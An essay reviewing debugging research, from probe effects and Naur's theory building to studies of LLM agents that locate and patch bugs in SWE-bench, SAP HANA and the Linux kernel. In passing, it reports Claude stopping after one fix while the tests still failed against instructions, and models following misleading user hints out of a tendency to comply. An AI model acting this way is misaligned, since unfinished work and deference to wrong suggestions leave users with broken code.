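Suppose one processor frees a block of memory while another is still using it, because a programmer forgot the lock that should make the first wait. The second processor usually finishes one microsecond too late, and the kernel crashes. Someone suspects the code that frees the block and adds a print statement just before it. Printing takes 20 microseconds, so the second processor now always finishes in time. The crash stops even though the lock is still missing, and the log shows an orderly sequence of events.

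A probe can disturb memory layout as well as timing, because an extra variable may move other data. In Zeller's sorting program, the stray value past the end of the array could then be a large number instead of 0, and the output would be correct. Compiling with debugging options can have the same effect.

People may mistake a run disturbed by a probe for reliable evidence. In a bisection, they then mark a bad version "good". In a repair, they can mistake the print statement for the fix. If a program normally fails one time in five but passes 14 runs in a row with the probe in place, the probe has probably suppressed the failure, which suggests that the cause involves timing or memory layout. A tester can also add delays at different points to see which of them make the failure more frequent.

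Record and replay is a more thorough solution. Most of what a program does follows from its code and starting state, so a recorder needs to save only what comes from outside or varies between runs: input, the results of system calls, the timing of interrupts, and the order in which threads run. A replay feeds this data back at the same points, and the program repeats the failing run exactly. The programmer can then add print statements or pause for an hour without changing what happens, because the recording fixes the order of events. A debugger can also work backwards from a corrupted memory cell to the instruction that last wrote to it, which would otherwise take repeated guesses and reruns. The Mozilla experiment used a more limited form of replay, which repeated the user's mouse and keyboard actions but not the browser's internal timing.

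However, the recorder is itself a probe, and it has to be running when the failure occurs. Some recorders let only one thread run at a time, which makes the threads' order easy to record but can hide failures that happen only when two processors act at once. Recording a kernel generally means recording a whole virtual machine. Even that might have missed the damage in the Xe bug, because the graphics card did that damage in its own memory.

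Developers also can't use a recording to test a repair. Once the code changes, the program may need input that the recording doesn't contain, or its threads may need to run in a different order. Developers can use replay to study what happened, but checking a prediction about what would happen after a change still takes a fresh run, which brings back the uncertainty about intermittent failures.

### A location without an explanation

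Even when these methods work, they mostly just narrow down where to look for the cause. In an example from Zeller's draft, a 755-character C program crashed the compiler GCC, and delta debugging cut the program to 77 characters. It then searched 31 optimisation options and found two that each prevented the crash. This makes an excellent bug report, but Zeller adds that it still doesn't identify the place in the compiler that causes the problem. The shortened program shows which conditions trigger the failure, and someone who knows the compiler has to work out why.

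A commit can mislead more seriously, because the change that makes a failure appear need not contain the defect. On Torvalds's machine, a bisection would have identified any commit that moved the page table onto the bad page as the cause. Undoing that commit, which is the recommended check on a bisection, would have removed the black screen, and the result would have been a patch for the symptom.

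KernelRCA comes closest to an explanation, since its chain connects the defect to the crash step by step. But the chain describes what happened in memory without explaining what the code was meant to do. For three of the 18 bugs in the user study, it improved participants' understanding only slightly. Gu and colleagues attribute this to participants not knowing how the relevant part of the kernel was supposed to work, even though they could follow the sequence of events.

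## How experienced programmers locate bugs, and where models differ

People who know how a program is supposed to work can sometimes find a bug without adding any checks. Rob Pike, who later helped create the programming language Go, recalls in *"The Best Programming Advice I Ever Got" with Rob Pike* that he learned this from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, while they were writing a compiler for a small graphics language at Bell Labs. Pike typed while Thompson stood behind him. When something broke, Pike added print statements, started a debugger and examined stack traces, which list the function calls in progress. Thompson ignored the code and thought about the problem. He often understood it before Pike did, and he was usually right.

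Pike attributes this to Thompson's mental model of the program. A failure meant either that the model was wrong or that the code didn't match it, and Thompson worked out which by thinking about how the failure could have happened. Pike believes this also leads to better repairs, because programmers who think first often find a larger design problem that would have caused more bugs, whereas those who go straight to the bug tend to fix it only where it shows up.

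This is Pike's memory of one exceptional programmer, Thompson, in a situation that suited the method. The two had just written the code themselves, so Thompson could probably remember most of it. Pike also concedes that choosing between thinking and using tools is largely a matter of style.

### What a program's builders know

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the main product of programming is a mental model like Thompson's, which Naur calls a theory. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of it corresponds to in the real world, justify the way the code is written, and see how to fit in a change. In Naur's view, the source code and documentation are by-products that can't contain the whole theory.

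One of his two examples is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would be useful. The programmers who ran the system at individual sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

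In the other example, a team extended a compiler that another team had written. The new team had the code and the design documents, and could consult the original team. Several of its major proposals still ignored facilities already built into the compiler, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

Naur thinks that nobody can write a theory down, because changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He holds that people can't state the criteria for such a resemblance, just as they can't for faces or tunes. He concludes that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", though a few lines later he says more mildly that an attempt would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original.

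The examples better support the milder version. The fault-finders had spent years with the system, and the site programmers might have matched them with the same experience. The second team had documentation that discussed the neglected compiler facilities at length, so it failed to use written information rather than lacking information that no text contains.

### Experts use probes too

Few programmers work the way Thompson did. For *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018), Beller, Spruit and colleagues surveyed 176 developers. Of these, 71.6% said they debug with print statements, slightly more said they read log files, and 81.3% said they use the debugger built into their programming environment. The researchers also recorded what 458 programmers did in two such environments over about two months, and only 28.8% ever started the debugger. Some of the gap between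 81.3% and 28.8% arises because half of the people recorded took part for six days or less and may not have had a bug to fix. The recording software could not detect print statements, so the 71.6% figure is based only on self-reports.

Programmers do not seem to replace probes, such as debuggers and print statements, with thought as they gain experience. In the survey, experience made no difference to whether people used a debugger. In the recordings, more experienced people spent somewhat more time in the debugger, although the correlation was weak (0.38, among 58 people) and they may have had harder bugs. Beller and colleagues quote Brian Kernighan as saying that the most effective debugging tool is "careful thought, coupled with judiciously placed print statements".

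Experts may differ from novices in how they treat evidence. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs* (Vessey, 1985), 16 programmers from one organisation explained their reasoning aloud while they debugged. Vessey classed programmers as experts if they could take in groups of lines as meaningful units. According to Vessey's conference paper of the same title (1985), the experts responded to what they found, while the novices were held back by early ideas about where the error was. Vessey used the same sessions to decide who was an expert, so the result is partly built into the method. But it fits Pike's story, in which Thompson treated every failure as possible evidence against his own mental model.

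### Diagnosing unfamiliar code

If Naur is right, people who have never seen a program should struggle to diagnose it. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues paid eleven professional engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, standard Unix tools with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. The participants didn't know the code. For each bug, they got a short report and a failing test, and the researchers asked them to spend about 45 minutes on it. Unlike the kernel developers who tried KernelRCA, they had to state the cause and write a patch.

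On average, about 85% of the participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug. They reported spending 32 minutes on the diagnosis and 16 on the patch. The few who disagreed with the majority rated their confidence at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the others. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of Naur's claim, at least for programs of this size, although people can agree on a wrong answer.

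General experience seems to have mattered a lot. In a pilot study, five graduate students who considered themselves advanced or expert C programmers together produced five patches in seven hours. The professionals took about 48 minutes per bug. They had no prior understanding of these programs either, so the difference must come from skill or experience they already had, or from their higher pay.

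The patches were much worse than the diagnoses. Of the 290 patches, 282 were plausible, meaning that the failing test now passed, but only 182 survived a code review. More than a third of the patches that passed the test were therefore wrong. Böhme and colleagues sorted the 108 incorrect patches by what was wrong with them:

| Problem with the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| It broke something that had worked before | 60 |
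| It fixed only part of the bug | 22 |
| It treated the symptom | 19 |
| It changed something that should have stayed as it was, such as an outside library | 7 |

In one of the bugs, the command `find -mtime -2` should have listed files less than two days old, but it listed files exactly two days old. A function that checks for a plus or minus sign also moved the program's reading position past the sign. When the program called the function a second time, it read only the 2 and interpreted it as "exactly two". One incorrect patch moved the position back only after a minus sign. The test passed, but searches with a plus sign, for files more than two days old, were still broken.

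These numbers suggest that a programmer's understanding of the program, which Naur called a theory, matters more for fixing a bug than for diagnosing it. Someone new to a program can trace the cause of one failure by following a single run, but has to know much more of the program to be sure that a fix breaks nothing else. The study can't confirm this, because nobody gave the same bugs to the tools' maintainers.

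Showing people where the defect is helps less than one might expect. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students a list of suspect lines ranked by a spectrum-based method. In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One made square blocks in a Tetris game rise when the player rotated them, and the other was in NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. Half the students had the list for the Tetris bug, and the other half had it for the NanoXML bug.

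Across all the students, the list made no significant difference on either bug. Among the ten strongest, those with the list took just under 9 minutes on the easier bug and those without it took about 14 and a half, but the list didn't help them on the harder one. In a follow-up with ten other students, moving the defective NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th place on the list didn't make the students faster.

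The students often failed to recognise the defect when they saw it. Of the ten who clicked on the defective line, nine kept using the list, for another ten minutes on average. Locations alone also did little to help the repair agents that Smytzek and colleagues tested. But the list may have discouraged students from patching only the symptom. The Tetris game stored the wrong number of orientations for the square, and quite a few students without the list, but none with it, changed the rotation code to work around the error instead of correcting the number.

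### Model patches beside accepted human ones

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' failed patches with the patches human developers wrote for the same problems. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. According to the benchmark's estimates, 91 of the 100 would each take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than an hour.

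Three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, attempted each task three times. They ran as agents in a deliberately simple program that let them use a command line for up to 250 steps but gave them no planning or search aids. Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed the benchmark's tests. Three of the researchers independently examined the 243 failures, comparing each patch with the human-written one and reading the agent's log to find the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

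| Where the attempt first went wrong | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Finding every place that needed a change | 17 | 7% |
| Choosing and working out the repair | 90 | 37% |
| Carrying out the edit | 4 | 2% |
| Meeting the demands of the tests, some of them unstated | 61 | 25% |

The models seldom failed because they couldn't find the right place in the code, which researchers on automatic repair have traditionally found the hardest part of debugging. However, most of these tasks were short, and Python's error messages usually name the line where a program stopped. The models also seldom failed because they gave up early, as Torvalds's AI did. Every attempt ended when the model submitted its work, and GPT-5 wrote nearly twice as much in failed attempts as in successful ones.

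The most common failure was a repair that fixed only part of the problem. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy crashed when a user asked for extra header rows in a text table. Claude repaired the code that writes such tables, but the code that reads them still expected the old number of header rows, so Astropy could not read the file it had written. The human developers changed both the writing and the reading code.

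Another 27 failures, nine for each model, came from following a misleading hint. For example, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn returns a list of thresholds, starting with one higher than any score in the data. When the scores were probabilities, that first threshold could be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The person who reported this suggested capping it at 1. Gemini did so, except when the highest score was already 1. In that case its code returned 2, so the original complaint still applied. The human developers ignored the suggestion and used infinity. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to a tendency to comply with users. The errors also resemble those of Vessey's novices, who were held back by early ideas.

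The mistake that seems most typical of agents occurred in only four attempts. In one of them, GPT-5 found the cause of another scikit-learn bug and chose the right repair, but the command it used to edit the file changed nothing and reported success. When the test failed again, GPT-5 concluded that its idea had been wrong and switched to a worse one. A person editing the file on a screen would probably have seen that the text had not changed. Like a wrong verdict in a bisection, the false report of success led the agent to discard the right answer.

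In 40 of the 61 failures in the last row, the researchers judged the patch correct and attributed the failure to the tests. One bug report for the web framework Django described a crash with one type of error, but the hidden tests also required the code to handle a second type. When the researchers added a general warning that bug reports may be incomplete, all three models handled both types. But prompts didn't help where a model lacked specialised knowledge, such as the rules of a technical standard.

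Jiang and colleagues conclude that models lack some of the judgement of human developers. Their comparison can't establish this, because it sets models' failed attempts against the one human patch that the project accepted and leaves out the developers' own failed attempts. The professionals in Böhme's study wrote partial repairs and broke working features, which are the same errors that Jiang and colleagues found in models.

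Models succeeded in 73% of their attempts, while 63% of the professionals' patches were correct. These figures also don't show that models are better, because the bugs were different and the models only had to pass tests. The professionals succeeded 97% of the time by the test they had.

### Can reading supply the theory?

An agent can read the history of changes, the discussions about them and old bug reports, which often give reasons that the code leaves out. This counts against one explanation for the models' errors, that they know only the program's text and so have no theory of the program in Naur's sense.

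Naur's argument doesn't rule out a language model having a theory of a program. His argument is about documents and rules, and it depends on the claim that nobody can state the criteria for recognising a resemblance. A language model doesn't need stated criteria, since it learns from examples, much as people learn to recognise faces. Naur also defines a theory by its owner's ability to explain, justify and adapt the program. By that definition, a model can have part of a theory, and people can test how much.

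More reading would have prevented only some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues describe. In one Django task, the models had to add an option to every type of database constraint. They all changed the main types but missed one in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. The information they needed was in the files they had, as it was for Naur's second compiler team, but they stopped looking too soon. In another task, Gemini didn't apply a rule about web headers that is in a public standard but not in Django's bug report. Access to the standard might have been enough to prevent that mistake. The second error type in the hidden tests was in neither the report nor any standard, so somebody had to tell the models to look beyond the report.

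Programmers can also pick up a wrong theory from the code's history, such as the one in the comment on the rounding in the Xe driver. Ghimiray's knowledge of that code didn't prevent the mistake either.

Naur's fault-finders kept what they learned, which gave them one clear advantage over an agent. An agent that has worked out how a subsystem fits together loses most of this knowledge when the session ends, unless it leaves notes, which Naur would count as more documentation. It then has to rebuild its theory for the next bug. Naur considered such rebuilding so slow and frustrating that he recommended discarding the program and writing a new one. An agent that can read thousands of lines in minutes may be fast enough to rebuild its theory for every bug, if reading is enough to find the cause.

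## Locating a bug by reading code, from a small library to the Linux kernel

When the code is small and the failure is easy to repeat, a model can often find a bug just by reading the code. *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* gives a first-hand example from late 2025. Filippo Valsorda, who writes cryptography code for the Go programming language, had spent four days on a new implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The implementation produced correct signatures but rejected all of them during verification. He looked for the cause for half an hour, then gave up and handed the problem to Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.1.

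Signing and checking both compute a value called w1, keeping only the leading part of each number in it, and the two results must match. Valsorda had merged this shortening with the step that writes w1 out as bytes, which worked for signing. But in checking, an earlier step had already shortened the numbers, so the merged function shortened them again. In decimal terms, keeping only the thousands of 7,312 gives 7, and doing the same to 7 gives 0.

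Claude identified this cause by reading the code, before it ran anything. It then confirmed the idea with a small test that repeated half of the checking procedure, and changed the code after that. Valsorda next restored the old version of the code to try Claude on two bugs he had already fixed himself.

| Bug | How Claude found it | Valsorda's time | Claude's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking shortened w1 twice | By reading, then a test to confirm | Gave up after half an hour | About 5 minutes |
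| Two built-in constants had the wrong values, so signing never finished | With print statements | "Maybe an hour or two" | Less than Valsorda |
| One value in the signature was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes | After a couple of wrong paths | Not stated, but "relatively easy" | Longer than for the constants |

The five-minute figure comes from a social media post by Valsorda (2025). In the second case, Claude stopped after correcting the constants, although the tests were still failing and the prompt had told it to get them to pass. Valsorda had to start a new session for the third bug.

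The first success also relied on more than reading code. Valsorda had already compared w1 in signing and checking, and he mentioned in his prompt that the values differed, which pointed Claude to the right part of the code. The other conditions were also nearly ideal: the package had five files, the tests took about two seconds, and published test data contained the correct signatures. Three bugs from one programmer are weak evidence of how often this works, and Valsorda discloses that Anthropic had given him a free subscription.

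Valsorda threw away Claude's fix for the first bug and wrote his own. He argues that nobody needs to trust a model used only to locate the bug. That is reasonable for someone who wrote the code last week and can check a suggestion in a minute. In a program that no single person knows, checking takes much longer, so the model's accuracy matters more.

### Crashes in a database with 35 million lines

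SAP HANA is a commercial database with more than 35 million lines of code. When software like this crashes, developers often have only the crash dump and can't reproduce the crash, for example because customers can't share their data. Spectrum-based localisation doesn't help, because recording which lines run slows HANA down so much that SAP does it only once a week.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Needle in the Crash Stack*, built AutoCrashFL, an agent that works from the crash dump and source code without running SAP's database. They tested it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 454 crashes that SAP's developers had already debugged. The median dump contains about 3.1 million tokens, 24 times as many as GPT-4o can take in and three times as many as Claude Fable 5.2 can. The agent therefore sees only two of the dump's more than 50 sections, one describing the type of crash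 and one containing the stack trace and any errors the program hadn't yet handled. It can also view the code around a given line and look up where a name is defined. It may use these tools up to 25 times per run, but it averaged 3.1 uses before it settled on an explanation and named the files at fault.

Kang and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each crash and combined the answers by vote. A run that named one file gave that file one point, and a run that named two gave each half a point. They compared the result with two simple rules that SAP's developers helped design.

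| Method | Correct file ranked first | Correct file in the top ten | Files listed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the order of the stack trace | 11% | 56% | 14.8 |
| Files from unhandled errors first, then the stack trace | 17% | 65% | 16.5 |
| AutoCrashFL | 30% | 56% | 3.8 |

The scoring is generous, because any file that the developers' fix changed counts as correct, and the average fix changed more than four.

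AutoCrashFL helped most when the program had shut itself down after a failed check, because the top of the stack trace then shows only the shutdown code. The agent ranked a correct file first in 28% of these crashes, compared with 11% for the better of the two rules. Its lead was smaller, at 32% to 28%, when the code had tried to use a null pointer (an empty address), which crashes a program immediately.

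The agent rarely looked far beyond the stack trace. Looking up definitions led it to a correct file outside the trace in only eight crashes, and it ranked a correct file first just as often without the lookup tool. Its advantage came mostly from choosing better among the files listed in the trace. On average, the trace listed only 37% of the files that the developers changed.

AutoCrashFL also reports a confidence score, which is the top file's points divided by the number of runs. The score measures how often the runs agree, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The top file was correct in only 38% of cases when the score was above 0.66, compared with 18% when it was 0.33 or lower.

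Kang and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. AutoCrashFL's confidence scored 0.357, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Rescaling the confidence to fit the results lowered the score to 0.199. Always saying 30%, the agent's average success rate, would score about 0.208, so even the rescaled confidence is only slightly better than a constant guess.

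The explanations were right less often than the locations. When GPT-4o compared them with summaries that a language model had written after each fix, it judged that the explanation for the top file matched in 25% of crashes. Some of these matches were loose. In one summary, the cause was a race condition (a bug that depends on which of two operations happens first) that arose when one job hit an error while others ran in parallel. In the part that Kang and colleagues quote, the matching explanation mentions only that the job queue might not be properly synchronised and that "potential issues might include race conditions", without explaining how the crash happened.

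### Bug reports from Linux users

A user whose laptop hangs on shutdown may have no crash dump to show which functions were running. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming System Complexity*, used reports from ordinary users to build LinuxFLBench, a test of fault localisation in the Linux kernel. They started with 2,138 closed reports from the kernel's public bug tracker that had a patch attached, and kept the 635 whose patch changed exactly one source file. Three people then removed reports that were too vague or that gave away the location or the fix, leaving 250.

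Three agents, all using GPT-4o, received each bug report and the matching kernel source, and ranked the files most likely to contain the bug. SWE-Agent, which explores the code freely, put the right file first in 41.6% of cases. AutoCodeRover, which has special search tools, did so in 38.8%, and Agentless, which follows fixed steps, did so in 36.8%. The best older method, which matches words in the report with names in the code, reached 22.8%. The kernel versions in the test averaged nearly 29,000 files, so 41.6% is a good result. But every agent put the right function first in less than 10% of cases, and a developer usually needs to know the function to start fixing the bug.

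The agents were much better at finding the right file when the bug report contained clues to it. Zhou and colleagues gave an agent 1 for ranking the right file first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The agents averaged 0.63 on reports with clues and 0.30 on reports without. The agents did worst on bugs that caused slow performance or failed boots, where many parts of the kernel could be responsible.

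Zhou and colleagues found two main reasons for the cases where all three agents failed. The first was that the agents reached the right area but picked a neighbouring file. In one case, a laptop showed the wrong battery and charger status. The agents picked the battery and charger drivers, but the defect was in the driver for the embedded controller, a small chip that both depend on. All three drivers are in the same folder.

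The second reason was that the agents considered too few causes. For a bug that made a computer hang on shutdown, they examined the general power-off code and missed a problem in how the kernel handled hardware state. Models made a similar mistake in the Django task, where they missed one type of database constraint because they stopped looking too soon.

Zhou and colleagues then developed LinuxFL+, which adds steps to address both problems. The model gets a list of every file in the folders the agent pointed to and chooses again. It also lists as many possible causes as it can, each with a file and a fix, first from its own knowledge and then using old messages from the kernel developers' mailing list. LinuxFL+ merges the resulting rankings. The share of reports with the right file in first place rose by 7 to 11 percentage points, reaching 52.4% for SWE-Agent. The added steps cost about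 4 cents per bug. The model was the same throughout, so some of the earlier failures came from poor guidance and missing background knowledge.

Using a stronger model helped about as much as adding the extra steps. On a random sample of 50 reports, Agentless ranked the right file first in 28% of cases with GPT-4o and 48% with GPT-5. With the extra steps, the figures were 46% and 54%.

### Newer models and remembered fixes

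In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) tested two much newer agents, built on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, on 80 kernel crashes. The developers had needed to revise their first fix for each crash, so these bugs were hard for people too. Each method wrote a patch, and Bai and colleagues checked whether it changed the same code as the developers' final fix.

| Method | Changed at least one correct file | Changed exactly the right functions |
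|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 65% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 62% | 15% |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 64% | 16% |

Surprisingly, two strong agents did no better than a single prompt. This may be partly because none of the methods could compile or run the kernel, so the stronger models couldn't use their ability to collect evidence. The crash report also contains clues to many of the answers. Among 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues examined, about 90% of the fixes were in the folder where the crash had surfaced. A weak model can locate many of these bugs by staying close to the report, while the rest may need facts the report doesn't contain. A patch that repairs the bug in a different place also counts as a miss here.

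Results for the LLVM compiler are similar. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that four frontier models found the defective files and functions only modestly more often than GPT-4o did.

All of these numbers could be too high if the models saw the fixes in training. Fixes to open-source software are public, and a model that remembers one doesn't have to diagnose the bug. There is some evidence of this for the Python bugs in SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study in which models such as OpenAI's o3-mini did worse at repairing bugs from outside the benchmark. The three agents tested on LinuxFLBench found the right file 17 to 32 percentage points less often than on SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of the kernel, but part of it may come from models remembering SWE-bench fixes.

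For kernel crashes, *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check for memorization. Its agent uses DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and reads the crash report, the kernel's log and the system calls that triggered the crash. On 279 crashes fixed by 2023, the agent ranked the right function first in 33% of cases. On 50 crashes that people reported and fixed after March 2025, which the model can't have seen, it did so in 48%.

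The newer crashes were easier, though. The defective function's name appeared in the evidence given to KernelDiag for 76% of them, compared with 59% of the older ones. Among the older crashes, KernelDiag ranked the defective function first 53% of the time when its name appeared in the evidence and 5% of the time when it didn't. At those rates, it would have ranked the right function first in about 42% of the newer crashes, and it did slightly better than that. There is no sign that it depended on remembered fixes, although 50 crashes are too few to rule out a small effect.

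The gap between 53% and 5% matters more than the question of memory. It suggests that much of what these tools do is pick the right name from a list the kernel has already printed. That is useful, since a trace can contain dozens of names, but it is a smaller achievement than finding the cause in code the report doesn't mention.

Readers can't rely on the clarity of KernelDiag's explanations to judge whether they are based on the right function. GPT-5.2 graded the explanations for clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. Those based on the right function averaged 4.28, and those based on the wrong one averaged 4.18.

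### Finding a flaw and explaining a failure

Finding a previously unknown flaw is a different task from explaining a given failure, and in some ways an easier one. These results are therefore consistent with AI now finding software flaws in huge numbers. Bai and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month.

A model searching for flaws can look anywhere and report whatever it finds. Suppose it reads 100,000 functions, 1,000 of which contain a flaw, and recognises one flaw in ten. It finds 100 flaws, and nobody notices the 900 it missed. Someone debugging a particular crash needs the model to find one specific defect, and at the same success rate it would fail nine times in ten.

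The two tasks also run in opposite directions. Someone looking for flaws starts with suspicious code, considers what could go wrong, and can often confirm a flaw by writing an input that triggers it. Diagnosing a failure means working back from a crash that many different defects could have caused, and the search may turn up a real flaw unrelated to the crash. If an agent investigating a frozen server finds a missing lock in a network driver, the lock may be worth adding, but the server could freeze again if something else caused the failure.

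A diagnosis is also harder to check, because more than a quarter of the 6,946 fixed kernel bugs had no reproducer. Bai and colleagues conclude that automatic tools now find kernel bugs faster than people can deal with them, while root-cause analysis still depends on experts. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws from Glasswing that had reached them at the time of that count.

### Comparing tests that are almost the same

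Existing records aren't enough to explain some failures. KernelDiag failed on a crash that began when a program tried to shrink the screen. If the kernel ran out of memory at that moment, it kept the old number of rows and columns. A later subtraction then produced a negative number, which the code treated as a huge positive one, and the kernel accessed memory far outside the screen's area. KernelDiag correctly flagged the change of screen size but couldn't connect it to the crash, because the records didn't include the values in between. Its developers suggest going back to probes by adding breakpoints or log messages in the suspicious functions.

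*Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoHiKer, a tool that adds simpler probes. It starts with a test program that crashes the kernel and has a language model write variants, each with one small change. It runs the variants until it has three that don't crash the kernel. The model then compares the passing and failing tests and infers what the crash depends on. It uses this explanation to rank files and then functions.

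In one example, the test asked the kernel to scan a process's memory, and the crash report pointed to the general code for managing memory and ending processes. CoHiKer tried three changes:

| Change to the test | Crash? |
|---|---|
| Use an invalid process number | no |
| Set the size given for the scan to zero | no |
| Use a different memory address | yes |

The crash happened only with a valid process and a real scan, but the address didn't matter. This pointed to the code that carries out the scan, in a file the crash report didn't mention. CoHiKer ranked that file first out of 18 candidates and then picked the function the developers later changed.

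The method resembles delta debugging, except that the model, rather than a fixed rule, chooses changes that should matter and keeps the test meaningful. That choice seems important. With DeepSeek-V3 on 210 reproducible crashes, CoHiKer ranked the right function first in 32.9% of cases, and in 26.8% without comparing tests. When a fuzzer's ordinary changes replaced the model's, the figure was 28.1%, so most of the benefit disappeared even though CoHiKer still ran tests.

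Against other tools, CoHiKer's lead was larger for functions than for files:

| Tool | Right file ranked first | Right function ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 52.9% | 21.0% |
| LinuxFL+ | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| CoHiKer | 55.2% | 32.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 56.85% for functions is the relative increase from 21.0% to 32.9%. The paper also reports similar accuracy on 21 bugs from after the model's release, so memorized fixes probably don't explain the results.

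CoHiKer still did poorly on the hardest cases, the 49 crashes whose reports didn't mention the defective file. It ranked that file first in only three of them. It put the file in its top ten in 27, compared with 15 for LinuxFL+ and 13 for Agentless, but a developer would still have to work through that list. CoHiKer also works only by changing the kernel's input and checking whether the kernel crashes, so it would not have recorded the outdated rows and columns that KernelDiag was missing.

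## Repairing kernel crashes when the agent can run the kernel

An agent that can compile and boot the kernel can test its own patches, which the agents on LinuxFLBench could not do. Since 2024, researchers have given agents a crash report, the kernel's source code and a machine that builds and runs the patched kernel, and counted how many crashes the agents can stop.

The crashes come from syzkaller, a fuzzer that generates small programs of up to ten system calls and keeps altering them until something in the kernel breaks. Syzbot runs syzkaller continuously on many kernel versions. It reports about 1,500 new findings a year, according to Nogikh's *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (2026). Some of these are warnings, which the kernel prints when one of its internal checks fails. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) classify 21% of the fixed syzbot bugs they studied as warnings.

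To test a patch, the system applies it, compiles the kernel, boots it in a virtual machine and runs the reproducer. The first of these experiments counted a bug as solved if the kernel then ran for ten minutes without crashing. A patch that passes is plausible but may still be wrong. The kernel has few tests that would show whether the patch broke something else, and a fuzzer's crash report has no human-written description of what should have happened.

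### The first agents

Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *KGym*, the first platform of this kind, and collected 279 crashes that developers had fixed between 2018 and 2023. They prompted models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet for patches. The best result was solving 2 of the 279 bugs, or 15 when the researchers revealed which files the developers had changed. In 2025 much of the same group built CrashFixer, which generated a hypothesis before editing any code and could try again after a failed test.

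*Code Researcher* (Singh, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent of the same name that searches the source code and commit history, writes a patch, and runs the kernel only to accept or reject that patch. Singh and colleagues could use only 200 of the 279 bugs, partly because 43 still crashed the kernel in their set-up even with the developers' own fix. With GPT-4o and five attempts per bug, Code Researcher stopped 48% of the crashes, compared with 31.5% for SWE-agent. It read about ten files per attempt, while SWE-agent read one or two. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote the patches, Code Researcher's score rose to 58%.

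Searching old commits seems to have helped Code Researcher. For a memory leak in a USB driver, the agent found the same commit that the developers blamed for the bug. Singh and colleagues also reran the agent without this search on the 96 bugs it had solved with GPT-4o, and it failed on 20 of them. The search probably accounts for fewer than 20, because results vary between runs and the agent would have failed on some of these bugs even with the search on.

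### Stating a hypothesis before editing

Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KAGENT*, present a later version of CrashFixer called kAgent. It follows fixed steps modelled on how kernel developers work:

1. Read the crash report, the source code and a record of function calls, and write several hypotheses, each with a cause and a plan for a fix.
2. Compare the hypotheses with the evidence and keep the best ones.
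3. Write several patches for a hypothesis, discard those that don't compile, and choose the one that fits the hypothesis best.
4. Build the kernel and run the reproducer. If it still crashes, use the result to revise the hypothesis or the patch.

The steps worked well on one bug that was still open when the researchers tried it. A function tried to enlarge a region of memory and stored the result in two places. If the attempt failed, both places held a null pointer, and the clean-up code crashed when it used one of them. The agent correctly identified this sequence in its hypothesis, and its patch delayed the second assignment until after the clean-up. Kernel developers were discussing the same change.

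Using Google's Gemini models, kAgent stopped 54.5% of the crashes in the kGym collection, and about 65% when it was given the names of the files the developers had changed. The 2025 CrashFixer experiments measured how much each part of the procedure added, using 117 bugs in smaller files. The agent was given the names of the right files throughout.

| Version of the agent | Crashes stopped, average of three runs |
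|---|---|
| Edit, compile and test | 34 |
| Also explain each edit | 42 |
| State a hypothesis first and discard patches that don't compile | 46 |
| Review the hypotheses before choosing one | 48 |
| Run four separate searches instead of one branching search | 55 |
| Choose the patch that best fits the hypothesis | 58 |
| Same procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 |

The agent fixed only about four more bugs when it stated a hypothesis first. The three runs of that version fixed between 39 and 51 bugs, so the gain could be chance, and part of it may come from discarding patches that didn't compile. With a newer model and the same procedure, the agent fixed about 18 more bugs.

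The record of function calls came from probing the running kernel, and it was difficult to collect. When Mathai and colleagues tried ordinary print statements, the kernel hung on 26% of the bugs, so they wrote the entries to a buffer in memory instead and recovered it from the crash dump. They then cut each record from thousands of calls to about a dozen around the crash. Overall, these records increased the number of crashes stopped by about 9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain was 14.6% on bugs in larger files, with no clear gain on bugs in smaller ones.

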